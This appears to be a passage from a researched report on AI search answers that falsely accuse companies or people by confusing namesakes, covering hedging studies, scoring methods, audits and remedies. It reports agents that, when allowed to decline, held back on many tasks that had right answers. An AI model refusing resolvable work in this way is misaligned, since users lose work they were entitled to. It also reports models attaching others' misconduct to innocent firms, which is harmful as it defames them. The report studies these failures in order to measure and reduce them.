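All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. Small differences therefore mean little, but the overall range is far too wide to be chance. Still, some hedges hardly work as warnings. People relied on "most likely", which implies that the answer could be wrong, as often as on "I am sure".

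Steyvers and colleagues gave 179 people answers rewritten to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure. The surer an answer sounded, the more confident people were in it. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An accusation with a list of details may therefore be more convincing than the bare claim, even if every detail comes from a page about another company.

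The researchers also simulated a system whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the responses for which the two happened to agree. Readers' estimates became more accurate. They were measured partly by calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by the stated confidence and compares that confidence with the share that are correct:

calibration error = Σ (n / N) × |average confidence − share correct|

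Here n is the number of answers in a group, N is the total number of answers, and Σ sums over the groups. If readers give a group of answers an average confidence of 85% and only 60% are right, that group has a gap of 25 percentage points. Matching the wording to the model's confidence reduced this error, but participants still did not choose more correct answers on the multiple-choice questions. They could better tell when to doubt an answer but didn't know enough to find the right one themselves.

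Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested a setting closer to AI search. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine, though the researchers had adapted them from real Microsoft Copilot responses. Half of these answers were wrong.

One group saw answers that all began with a plain "Yes" or "No", like the Munich overviews. In two other groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, began instead with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). A fourth group worked without AI.

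| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

The first-person hedges reduced agreement and confidence and increased accuracy. The differences between impersonal hedges and plain answers were smaller and not statistically significant. That matters because AI Overviews tend to be impersonal, as with "there are indications" in the second Munich overview. But in a comparison of hedged and unhedged answers within the same group, the impersonal hedge cut agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, a larger drop than the first-person hedge produced. It is therefore not clear that impersonal hedges are weaker.

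Neither first-person nor impersonal hedges removed the harm from wrong AI answers. When the AI was wrong, people shown answers without hedges got the question right 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without AI. When the wrong answer carried a hedge, people were right 52.0% of the time if the hedge was in the first person and 48.0% if it was impersonal.

There is less agreement about whether hedges make people check. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people without AI reported searching the internet for 92.9% of their answers, compared with 19.1% in the group with plain AI answers. Adding a first-person hedge to an individual AI answer raised the figure from 23.0% to 34.1%. Some participants treated the links as a check without opening them. One wrote that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, "then I assumed it was the right answer."

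In a later study with many more people, Li and Aral signalled uncertainty differently, using coloured highlighting to show how confident the AI was in parts of the text. The highlighting reduced trust and willingness to share, even when some of it indicated high confidence. But people also clicked less and spent less time on the results. Doubt may lead some people to investigate and others to lose interest.

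Confident wording is a problem partly because models are sometimes confident when they are wrong, so readers who believe a model whenever it sounds sure will believe it too often. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that current models are still overconfident on average, particularly on hard tasks, although they are underconfident on the easiest ones.

### Why accusations are different

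These experiments used trivia, exam, medical and policy questions, so applying their results to accusations is an extrapolation. People taking a quiz have to decide whether an answer is true, but someone choosing a roofer can reject one over a small suspicion without deciding whether the accusation is true.

Suppose the homeowner in Leeds has to pay a £3,000 deposit, which she would lose if the firm were dishonest. Another roofer would do the same work for £150 more. Switching makes financial sense if she thinks the probability of fraud is above 5%, because her expected loss with the first firm is then more than £150. A hedge that lowered her belief in the accusation from 80% to 20% would count as a great success in a quiz experiment, but she would still hire the other roofer.

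Hedging made almost no difference in a direct test with accusations. In *Clear judgments based on unclear evidence*, Baum, Rabovsky and colleagues (2018) showed 32 German participants photographs of strangers while playing sentences about them. Some sentences were neutral, some stated that the person had done something terrible, and some reported the same kind of act with a marker of doubt such as "allegedly" or "people say". Participants later saw the faces again and judged each person as negative or neutral.

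Participants judged people negatively 95% of the time after hearing the accusation as fact and 93% after hearing it as an allegation, compared with 7% for people described neutrally. Average likeability ratings on a five-point scale were 1.82, 1.84 and 3.38, respectively. Measurements of brain activity also showed no difference between fact and allegation. In a second experiment with 24 people, 92% of judgements were negative in both cases. Hedged praise worked about as well as plain praise, so the result does not seem to come only from caution about dangerous people.

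The participants had noticed the hedges. Those in the second experiment rated the plain accusations 7.70 for trustworthiness on an 11-point scale and the hedged ones 6.45. This difference is modest, and stronger wording than "allegedly" might have had more effect. The accusations were also extreme, including one about a woman drowning her baby, and participants heard each several times. With so few participants, the experiments could easily have missed a small benefit from hedging. They also covered only individuals, not companies or purchases.

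Older research on innuendo suggests that hedging may reduce harm slightly. In 1981, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues studied headlines that hinted at wrongdoing, for example by asking a question about it. These headlines persuaded readers less than direct accusations did but still left a negative impression, even when the source had little credibility.

Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) suggest in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* that people who hear a leading question assume the questioner had a reason for asking it, so they treat the question itself as evidence. An autocomplete suggestion that adds "scam" to a company's name might have a similar effect before any answer appears, although people may understand that it only reflects what others have typed.

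People can also remember a hint as a fact. Those who hear testimony that a man ran up to a burglar alarm tend to remember that he rang it, even if they were warned about such inferences. A reader who correctly understood that a firm "may have defrauded customers" might therefore tell a neighbour days later that the firm defrauds customers.

### How far a correction can undo it

Corrections reduce the effect of false information but often don't remove it. Psychologists call one form of this belief perseverance. In typical experiments, people get false feedback on how well they did at a task, and it still affects how they judge their own ability after they learn it was false.

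*The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* describes two experiments with news stories that either stated or only implied a false cause for an adverse outcome. A correction helped with both kinds of story, but much less when the false cause had only been implied.

This is a reason not to assume that indirect wording is always safer. It applies less to a hedge like "may have defrauded customers", which states the accusation openly and only expresses doubt about its truth. The closer parallel is an answer that combines true sentences about different companies, as in the Corvane example, and this kind of error may be the hardest to correct.

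A correction also has to reach the people who saw the error. A newspaper can print one for roughly the same readers, but an AI answer may be different the next time someone searches. Changing the answer helps later users but not a customer who has already hired another firm. Corrections tend to work better when they replace the false explanation with another one, and in cases of entity confusion they can include the true explanation that the accusation was about somebody else.

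### Doubt about the fact or about the company

Most hedges express doubt about whether something happened, but in entity confusion the event itself may not be in doubt. A court did fine the Bristol roofer, so an answer stating that Corvane Roofing "may have" taken deposits without starting work casts doubt on the event when the doubt should be about which company was involved.

| Wording | What it leaves uncertain | What the homeowner in Leeds could reasonably conclude |
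|---|---|---|
| "A court fined Corvane Roofing." | Nothing | The local firm broke the law |
| "Corvane Roofing may have cheated customers." | Whether it happened | The local firm is under suspicion |
| "A court fined a firm called Corvane Roofing, which may be a different company." | Which firm it was | She needs to find out which firm was fined |
| "A court fined Corvane Roofing of Bristol, a separate company from the Leeds firm." | Nothing | The fine has no bearing on the local firm |

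The third wording hedges about the company's identity, so the reader knows to check it, for example by looking for an address or a company number. The "may have" in the second wording gives her no reason to suspect that there are two firms. The fourth wording is better still, but a system can write it only if it has evidence that the companies are separate.

A model that has already treated the two companies as one cannot include this doubt in its answer, so instructions to sound more cautious would only produce more answers like the second one.

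Hedges about identity can also do harm because they place an innocent person's name beside an accusation, as the "potential match" alerts on credit reports did in the US case TransUnion v. Ramirez. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes an experiment in which 47 students read made-up crime reports. Each report had a photograph of one person involved, such as a victim or prosecutor, and some had a headline about someone else. Those headlines still affected how positively the students felt about the person in the photograph. If the same happens with companies, a warning not to confuse two firms could slightly damage the innocent one, and leaving out the irrelevant accusation would be safer.

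### When every answer has a hedge

A hedge is informative only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose 10 of a system's 100 answers are wrong. If it hedges 90% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, it hedges 9 wrong answers and 27 right ones, so a hedged answer has a 25% chance of being wrong. If it instead hedges 90% of both, a hedged answer has the same 10% chance of being wrong as any other, and the reader learns nothing from the hedge.

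Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues responded to hedges even though the hedges were placed at random and were therefore uninformative. But the participants saw only eight answers, and the researchers caution that people may behave differently when they use a system repeatedly. Someone who sees "allegedly" in every answer about a company will probably start to ignore it.

Readers may also reinterpret routine hedges. In the same experiment, 102 of the 186 people who saw hedges thought the AI couldn't answer the question properly, and a few others suggested it was avoiding liability or trying to appear thoughtful. A mild hedge might even make an answer more persuasive. In a test with 156 players of the word-guessing game Codenames, AI advice that expressed medium uncertainty earned more trust than advice that sounded very sure or very unsure, regardless of its accuracy.

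Companies have a commercial reason to avoid first-person hedges, which are more noticeable than impersonal ones. In Kim and colleagues' study, first-person hedges reduced people's willingness to use a fictional search engine from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while impersonal hedges did not reduce it.

Hedging only some claims can also mislead readers. In an experiment with 5,271 people, warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Similarly, if an AI answer uses "allegedly" for only the first of four accusations against a company, readers may assume that someone has verified the other three.

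## How is entity confusion measured, and how common is it?

Entity confusion is common in tests built around shared names, and audits of live products count errors of all kinds, but no published study shows how often AI answers accuse the wrong person or company. The usual scoring methods can also give a perfect score to an answer that merges two people into one.

### How a merged answer can score 100%

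One widely used measure, FActScore, splits an answer into short sentences that each make a single claim. It then checks every claim against a collection of sources, such as Wikipedia:

FActScore = claims that the collection supports / all claims

Citation recall is similar but checks the text against the documents the answer cites. Both measures check each claim separately, so a fact about a namesake counts as correct if a page about that namesake supports it.

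Chiang and Lee proposed a stricter measure, D-FActScore, which sorts the claims into groups before checking them. Two claims go into the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge might think they are about the same individual. For each group, entity linking then finds the real person who fits the claims best, and only that person's page counts as support:

D-FActScore = claims supported by the page of their group's entity / all claims

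Suppose an answer about Tom Arkwell the dentist contains six claims, two of them from a report about Tom Arkwell the plumber. The answer reads as if it describes one man, so all six claims form one group. Most of them fit the dentist, so the checker uses only his page.

| Claim | True of | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is a dentist | Dentist | 1 | 1 |
| He qualified in 2004 | Dentist | 1 | 1 |
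| He works in York | Dentist | 1 | 1 |
| He treats children | Dentist | 1 | 1 |
| A court convicted him of drink-driving | Plumber | 1 | 0 |
| He lost his licence for a year | Plumber | 1 | 0 |
| Score | | 6/6 = 100% | 4/6 = 67% |

The merged biography of Dick Hanley gets the same two scores in the study, and the score for John Hemming's merged biography drops from 100% to 71%.

Three people checked 300 such biographies by hand, 100 from each of three models. The average scores were:

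| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 |

Llama beat Tulu on the ordinary score but did worse on the stricter one. Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which made its individual claims accurate, but Tulu was better at keeping namesakes separate. According to the paper's summary, four open models have a gap of over ten points, but in the detailed results only Llama 2 13B has one that large.

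These figures are now history, and because every name in the test was ambiguous, they never showed how often ordinary answers went wrong.

Automatic scoring also underestimated the problem. When GPT-3.5 models grouped and checked the claims in the same biographies, the gap was 8.9 points instead of 16.4 for Llama 2 13B, and 2.4 instead of 6.2 for ChatGPT. Hand checking is slow and expensive, so a large audit would probably have to rely on automatic scoring.

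D-FActScore can also miss entity confusion. It scores an answer against the entity the answer fits best, which may not be the one the user asked about. If a homeowner asks about Corvane Roofing in Leeds and every claim in the answer fits the Bristol firm, the score is 100%. This didn't matter in Chiang and Lee's study, which gave the models only a name, so a biography of anyone with that name was acceptable. A test for false accusations would have to specify the correct entity in advance.

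It also gives every claim equal weight, so an answer with 19 correct claims and one false report of a conviction scores 95%. It needs sources that are already sorted by entity, as Wikipedia's pages are. On the open web, the checker would first have to work out which pages concern which Corvane Roofing, a problem the system it is checking may have failed to solve.

Ordinary scores should work better when the names differ, as in the Munich case, because a strict checker would mark the accusation as unsupported. But it would mark an invented claim the same way, so the score would not show how many errors came from confusing two companies.

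### Sorting errors by type

Leung and colleagues tried to separate such errors in their 2025 classification of 16 types. In one example, they asked a retrieval-augmented system what sentences two defendants, Q. Ruiz and M. Ward, had received in different courts. The correct answer was five years for Ruiz and four for Ward. The system gave Ward's sentence correctly, but for Ruiz it gave only a 30-day deadline to appeal. The researchers say the model wrongly treated facts about the two defendants as related and combined them.

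They call this type of error "misinterpretation". Their automatic classifier put 178 of 832 wrong answers (21%) in this category and only 34 in fabricated content. With better splitting and retrieval, the number of wrong answers fell to 534, but 164 were still misinterpretations. The changes therefore did little to reduce errors the model made while reading the passages.

However, misinterpretation covers any misuse of a retrieved passage, and the study does not report how much of it involved entity confusion. The counts are also rough, because the classifier's labels often differed from those of the human annotators.

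### Agents that pick the wrong entity

Babu and Indukuri (2026) counted wrong entities directly, though in actions rather than written answers. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, they gave 60 office tasks to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software. An agent might have to email "Alex" about a product launch when there was more than one Alex. They recorded separately whether the agent chose the right tool, such as the email program, and whether it chose the right person, document or event.

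Five models attempted each task with six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs. They never chose the wrong tool, but with the four methods that pushed them to act, they acted on the wrong entity in 24% to 26% of runs. A test that checked only the choice of tool would have missed all of these errors, much as FActScore misses a biography that merges different people.

Most of the errors came from tasks where the agent had to pick the right calendar event from clues such as its date or purpose, and from tasks where the instruction fitted several targets equally well, so any action counted as wrong. The error rate was 20% when people or objects shared a name, and zero for documents with similar titles and for easily confused customer accounts. Babu and Indukuri designed the tasks to be confusing and caution that the rates do not estimate how often deployed agents make such errors.

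The other two methods let agents ask for clarification or decline to act. This eliminated wrong-entity actions, but the share of tasks completed fell from about 75% to 32% with one method and 26% with the other. Judging by the published figures, only about 8% of the tasks were impossible to resolve, so the agents mostly held back on tasks that had a right answer. A low error rate therefore means little without a measure of how often the system declined to act.

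Babu and Indukuri also weight errors by the harm they could do, so deleting the wrong document counts for more than opening the wrong one. A test of AI answers could similarly count a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime more heavily than a wrong birthplace.

### Why one attempt per question misleads

In most tests, a model answers each question once, but it may answer correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

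If c of the six answers are correct, the ordinary score is c/6. The researchers also calculated the chance that four answers picked at random from the six would all be correct:

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c correct ones. If a model gets five of the six answers right, its ordinary score is 83%, but the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%. The strictest score multiplies these chances for the four variants in a group, so a model that got five out of six on every variant would score (1/3)⁴, or about 1%.

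The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% when it had to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%, respectively. The gap between the two models grew from 6.6 points to 29.4.

On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Repeating a question reveals more of the occasional errors, and rewording it can reveal errors that the original wording never triggers.

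These percentages don't apply to entity confusion, because the models could not search the web and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. But the same arithmetic applies to false accusations. Suppose a search for a company's name produces a false accusation once in 100 times. Someone who tests it once has a 99% chance of missing it. If 100 customers run the same search and each gets a newly written answer, the chance that at least one sees the accusation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

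The answers about Verlagshaus24 and Wolf River Electric also varied in this way. A single result therefore doesn't prove that a company is safe or show how many people saw a bad answer.

### Audits of live products

The largest public check of Google's AI Overviews was run for *The New York Times* by Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, reports that Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions. The overviews were accurate 85% of the time in the first round and 91% in the second, after Google had moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3.

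Over the same period, the cited pages became less likely to support everything in a correct overview. The article reports that 37% of correct answers had incomplete support in October and 56% in February. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the company's own account, shows that these figures come from only the 158 questions it could compare across both rounds. They are also shares of all 158 overviews, not just the correct ones. As shares of correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%, which is still a large rise, though from a small sample.

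The February results for Gemini 3 are based on more data. Oumi could assess 1,609 overviews, of which 91% answered the question correctly and 39% were both correct and fully supported. Those overviews contained 4,876 claims, and the cited sources supported 67% of them.

However, an unsupported claim may still be true. Oumi compared the answer to each question with a known correct answer but did not check whether the overview's other claims were true. An overview could give the correct opening date for a company, wrongly attribute another company's fraud conviction to it, and still count as accurate. The support check would probably flag the conviction, but only as one of many unsupported claims.

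Oumi used AI models for the checking. Staff reviewed a small sample by hand, including 25 accurate overviews, and found few mistakes. The company also had to assume that Google's model received only the quoted parts of the cited pages. If it received more, some of the "unsupported" claims may have had support that Oumi could not see.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. Webb replies to the first objection that Gemini models score within about 3% of their usual result on a corrected version of the test. The second objection is stronger, at least for estimating harm. The article's figure of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour from Google is based on more than 5 trillion searches a year. It is accurate only if nearly every search produces an overview and people's questions are as hard as the test's. Li and Aral's results contradict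 the first of these conditions.

The other large audit, the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers news. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 30 questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?"

The journalists found at least one significant issue, one that could materially mislead a user, in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems affected 31% of answers and accuracy problems 20%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% or less for the other assistants. The journalists had asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, and the report suggests that this may have led Gemini to credit broadcasters without linking to them. The sourcing figure might therefore be lower for ordinary questions.

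Some of the errors were entity confusion. For example, ChatGPT attributed a statement by Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, to President Zelensky, although the cited article named the right speaker. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations, but that figure includes invented and altered quotations as well as misattributed ones.

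The broadcasters' companion guide, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), has a category for misrepresented "entities and relations". In one example, ChatGPT confused the Gulf of Mexico with the Persian Gulf. Another category covers quotations attributed to the wrong speaker. The guide gives examples of these errors but no counts.

The assistants may have improved since then. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, though the two rounds used slightly different methods. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 results.

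### What it would take to find the rate

Neither audit was designed to find false accusations. SimpleQA asks for facts with one known answer, and the broadcasters asked mostly about major news and famous people. In the documented cases, the victim is usually a small company or a little-known professional, and the question is usually whether they have done something wrong. The seven documented incidents can't be used to calculate a rate either, because nobody knows how many similar searches gave correct answers or how many victims never noticed.

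Researchers could build a suitable sample from names rather than questions by drawing companies at random from a business register. They would search for each company by name, both alone and with words such as "reviews", "lawsuit" or "scam", repeat the searches on different days, and save each answer with its sources. Then they would check each accusation against court records and other evidence, and ask the company about it. They would count an accusation as entity confusion if it was true only of someone else, and as an invention if it was true of nobody.

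Measuring the rate of false accusations would require a large sample. If one answer in 1,000 contained a false accusation, a test of 1,000 answers would have a 37% chance of finding none. Even 3,000 answers without one would show, with about 95% confidence, only that the rate was below one in 1,000. Repeated searches for the same company tend to produce the same errors, so adding companies would help more than adding repetitions.

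An average could also hide a serious risk to a few companies. Suppose 2% of companies share a name with one accused of fraud, and 5% of answers about those companies wrongly apply the accusation to them. If answers about all other companies were correct, the overall error rate would be only 0.1%. Researchers should therefore include extra companies with accused namesakes and report the results for that group separately. They would still need companies without accused namesakes in the sample, because Wolf River Electric's trouble did not come from a shared name.

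They should also record the wording of correct answers as well as false ones. Kelly and colleagues found hedges in 39% of the failed cases they examined from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. But they did not check correct answers for hedges, so readers cannot tell from these figures whether a hedge is a useful warning.

Outside researchers could do all of this and still not know how many people see a false accusation. That number depends on how often people type each search and how often an AI answer appears, and only the search engine companies have those records.

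## What reduces entity confusion and false accusations?

The most dependable remedy is probably to check, before showing an answer, that the source supports each accusation and is about the same company. Measures earlier in the process, such as identifiers and separate storage for each entity, have done very well in tests, but mostly on collections whose builders knew every entity in advance. None of the studies below tested a remedy on false accusations in a live search engine. Every remedy also has a drawback, such as slower answers or the loss of true warnings.

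### Identifying the company before the search

Several companies can share a name, but each has its own registration number. A system could work out which company the user means, look up its number and use that number to identify it from then on.

Amin tested this idea on US company filings, where the Securities and Exchange Commission gives each company and each company insider a number. One of the systems in the study used a knowledge graph, a database that stores entities and the links between them. It answered questions in four steps:

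1. The model wrote a query to find a person's number and the companies where that person was an officer or director.
2. Ordinary program code fetched each company's subsidiaries and annual reports.
3. The program used the reports' filing numbers to extract the relevant text.
4. The model wrote an answer from that text, with citations.

Amin compared it with plain passage retrieval and with the system whose database queries had confused three people named Lozano. The tokens in the last row are word fragments, and the number of them determines what a model costs to run.

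| | Knowledge graph | Database queries | Passage retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions solved on all three attempts (of 20) | 16 | 10 | 3 |
| Successful attempts on questions about a named insider (of 15) | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| False statements (in 60 attempts) | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Average time per answer | 4.6 s | 10.0 s | 1.3 s |
| Tokens used | 520,929 | 144,068 | 118,185 |

For a question about Monica Lozano, the database queries returned companies connected with Mariano and Santiago Lozano. The knowledge graph kept those companies out of the results because its first step identified her by number, before the system fetched any text. But the three Lozanos have different first names, so searching by full name might have worked too. The example does not show how the system would choose between two people called Monica Lozano.

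Amin also found that better access to data can make a system less safe. While preparing the test, Amin added a sentence to the instructions explaining how the databases stored company names. The system that wrote database queries then started answering questions it had previously declined and made more false statements.

The study is small, and Amin both built the graph and wrote the questions. The graph also passed only 6 of 15 attempts at counting questions, such as which audit firm has the most clients, while the database queries passed all 15. A bigger problem for web search is that identifiers help only if documents contain them. The companies' lists of subsidiaries didn't include identifiers, so the graph had to match names, and it linked only 246 of 200,869 subsidiaries to companies that file their own reports. Many of the rest presumably never file any. Customers complaining on a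 forum also rarely give a company's registration number.

Entity linking can fill that gap by using the surrounding text. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a linker that used context to correctly identify the Roman god Mercury in a text that also mentioned the planet, even though the database had linked the name to the planet 53 times and to the god 16 times. The linker can also report that no entry matches. Search engines need this option for small firms, because a linker that must always return a match would give an unknown roofer the identity of a better-known one.

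If two candidates remain, the system can ask the user which one they mean. Asking "Do you mean the firm in Leeds or the one in Bristol?" would settle the Corvane case. But too many such questions would make a search engine tiresome. In Babu and Indukuri's tests of office agents, letting the agents ask or decline eliminated actions on the wrong entity but left far more tasks unfinished. The system also has to notice that there are two firms before it can ask, and asking would not have helped Wolf River Electric, whose name was not ambiguous.

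### Keeping names attached in the index

The easiest change to an index is to put the missing name back into each passage. Reuter and colleagues roughly halved the share of retrieved passages that came from the wrong legal document by adding a short summary to each passage. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes an even simpler method for research papers, which is to add the paper's title to every paragraph in the index. In a test with 200 questions, this greatly improved retrieval, and all five models gave better answers. The models never saw the added titles, so their answers improved because the search found better passages.

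A title helps only if it identifies the entity, as in "Corvane Roofing of Bristol fined" rather than "Beware of rogue roofers". For accusations, it also seems sensible to show the name to the model that writes the answer.

A more thorough approach is to store each entity's information separately. *MES-RAG* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) does this for questions about cars. A model first identifies the car in the question, using a fixed list and the earlier conversation. The system then searches only that car's data. If the car is not in the database, the system tells the user so instead of searching the nearest alternative.

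The test used 2,400 text questions and data on 274 vehicle brands. Separate storage raised the share of searches with the right result in first place from 39% to 97%. Answer accuracy, graded by GPT-4o with half marks for partly correct answers, rose from 58% to 83%. Four other, more elaborate retrieval methods also improved, by 12 to 14 percentage points. In one example, the original system gave the wheelbase of the Alpha S car as 2,980 mm, while the new one gave the correct 2,915 mm.

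Even with nearly perfect retrieval, about a sixth of the marks were lost. Cars are also an easy case, since manufacturers choose distinctive names and the full list is short. A search engine would have to build its list from the web, including firms with only one page about them.

Filtering is a compromise that keeps one index but restricts each search to passages labelled with the right entity. Amin expects that a filter on Moderna's number would have fixed the search that returned other companies' supply-chain risks, but did not test this. The filter has to be part of the search. An early version of Amin's system searched first and filtered afterwards, which left no passages even though 164 in the collection matched. Dropping the filter when a search returns nothing would bring back the original problem.

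### Merging and splitting entities by mistake

All these methods depend on sorting information by entity correctly, which can go wrong in two ways. In a merge error, the system treats two entities as one, so it attributes the Bristol firm's fine to the roofer in Leeds. In a split error, the system treats one entity as two. If the Bristol firm also trades under another name, the system might record the fine under only one of them, and customers who looked up the other would see no warning.

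GPTKB 2.0, a database of 1.6 million entities extracted from a language model's parametric knowledge, provides some of the best figures on both errors. For each new name, the system finds the five most similar existing entries, and a model classifies the name as a match for one of them, a new entity, or uncertain. If the entity seems new, the model writes a short description of it and compares that with existing entries of the same name.

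According to *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, people checked 100 cases of each type of decision:

| Decision | Correct |
|---|---|
| Merged entries with the same name | 98% |
| Merged entries with different names | 91% |
| Kept entries with the same name separate | 100% |
| Left no duplicate under a similar name | 95% |

The most common error was merging entities with different names, which happened in 9% of the sampled merges. This is the same kind of error as the false "also known as" in the Munich case. In a search engine's database, such an error could affect every answer about both companies until someone corrected it.

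The second comparison reduced both wrong merges and duplicates. In a version without it, the system wrongly merged 5 of 100 new entities into existing ones, and 22 of 100 merged entries had a duplicate elsewhere in the database. But more checks take more time and money. Building the full database took 70 days and 47.7 million calls to commercial models, at a cost of $6,992. That is cheap for 1.6 million entities, but the web has far more entities and changes daily.

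Requiring stronger evidence, such as a matching registration number, before merging two entries would protect innocent firms. It would also help dishonest firms that change their names to escape complaints, because their old records would no longer be linked to their new names. Hu and colleagues let users see which candidates the system considered for each name and why it merged them. Someone whose company was wrongly linked to another firm's record could use this to find the faulty decision.

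### Writing about each entity separately

If passages about several companies still reach the model, the system can keep it from combining them into one account. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, give each document to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, which answers the question from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a summary. The agents can revise their answers after reading the summary, and the process repeats for a few rounds.

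In their example, someone asks when Michael Jordan was born. One document is about the basketball player, born in 1963, and another is about a professor of the same name, born in 1956. A third gives a false date of 1998 for the player. The aggregator should report both real dates, each with the right man, and leave out the false one.

The method, MADAM-RAG, improved results on AmbigDocs, Lee and colleagues' set of questions about shared names. With Llama 3.3 70B, it scored 11.4 points higher than a method that groups the documents and filters out unreliable ones. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 11.5 points higher than putting all the documents into one prompt. On a test of whether models resist false documents, the gain was as much as 15.8 points.

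Wang and colleagues then wrote a harder test, RAMDocs, with 500 questions that combine shared names with false and irrelevant documents. The best ordinary method got only 32.6% of the questions fully right. MADAM-RAG helped, but still had trouble when one answer had many more supporting documents than another. This matters for accusations because a court fine might produce a dozen news reports about the Bristol roofer, while the firm in Leeds has only its own website.

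The method is also slow and expensive. With six documents and three rounds, six agents and an aggregator make 21 calls to the model instead of one.

*X-MADAM-RAG* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026), a later study, suggests that the approach can fail if the agents misread their documents. It tested a variant on 300 questions with Chinese and English documents that sometimes contradicted each other. A model took a possible answer from each document, and a program with fixed rules grouped the matching answers. The variant got 96.7% of the questions right, compared with 87% when the model read all the documents in one prompt.

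But a simple program with no language model got 100% by looking for phrases such as "the answer is", because the test documents followed templates that gave the answers away. When the researchers removed these phrases and tested 100 of the questions, the simple program got none right and their own method fell to 30%. The single prompt still got 65%, and a version that grouped the documents by language got 68%.

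The method's errors came from extracting answers from ordinary prose, not from its grouping rules. When the researchers supplied the correct answer from each document, the rest of the method worked perfectly. The study used one small model from 2024, and a stronger model would probably do better. But a system that separates documents still has to work out who each one is about, and a passage that no longer includes the company's name may not contain that information.

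The variant produced fewer answers that none of the documents supported, 5% compared with 19% for the single prompt. That could make it safer for questions that involve accusations, though a system can also score low by finding nothing, as the simple program did.

### Checking accusations before showing them

After the model has written an answer, the system can compare each accusation with the passage it cites. An ordinary support check asks only whether the passage reports the event. A check for entity confusion has to ask two more questions:

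- Is the passage about the company in the answer, judging by its address, registration number, owner or website?
- Did this company commit the act, or does the passage mention it as a victim, a witness or the reporter?

The second of these would have caught the error about the court reporter Martin Bernklau, because his articles named other people as the offenders.

The checker needs enough information to identify the entity the answer is about. Hu and colleagues had an AI system with web access check 1,000 statements from GPTKB 2.0. When given a description of the entity along with its name, the system labeled 92.8% of the statements true and 0.5% false. Without the description, it labeled 80% true and 7.7% false. The statements were the same, so many of the extra rejections were probably mistakes. A checker given only the name "Corvane Roofing" could make the opposite mistake and accept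 a fine that belongs to the other firm.

How strict should the check be? Suppose the system is considering an accusation that has probability p of being true of this company. Let F be the harm from publishing it if it is false, and M the harm from leaving it out if it is true. The expected harm is (1 − p) × F from publishing and p × M from leaving it out. Publishing is better if p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

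p > F / (F + M)

If a false accusation and a missing warning are equally harmful, the system should publish any accusation that is more likely true than false. If a false accusation does ten times as much harm, the system should publish only when the probability that the accusation is true exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. A birthplace needs no such threshold, since getting one wrong rarely hurts anyone. Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning when they propose penalizing wrong answers on tests.

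A strict check also removes true warnings. In a hypothetical example, a system drafts 1,000 accusations, of which 900 are true of the company in the answer and 100 are about someone else.

| Check | True warnings shown | True warnings removed | False accusations shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| Moderate | 855 | 45 | 20 |
| Strict | 675 | 225 | 2 |

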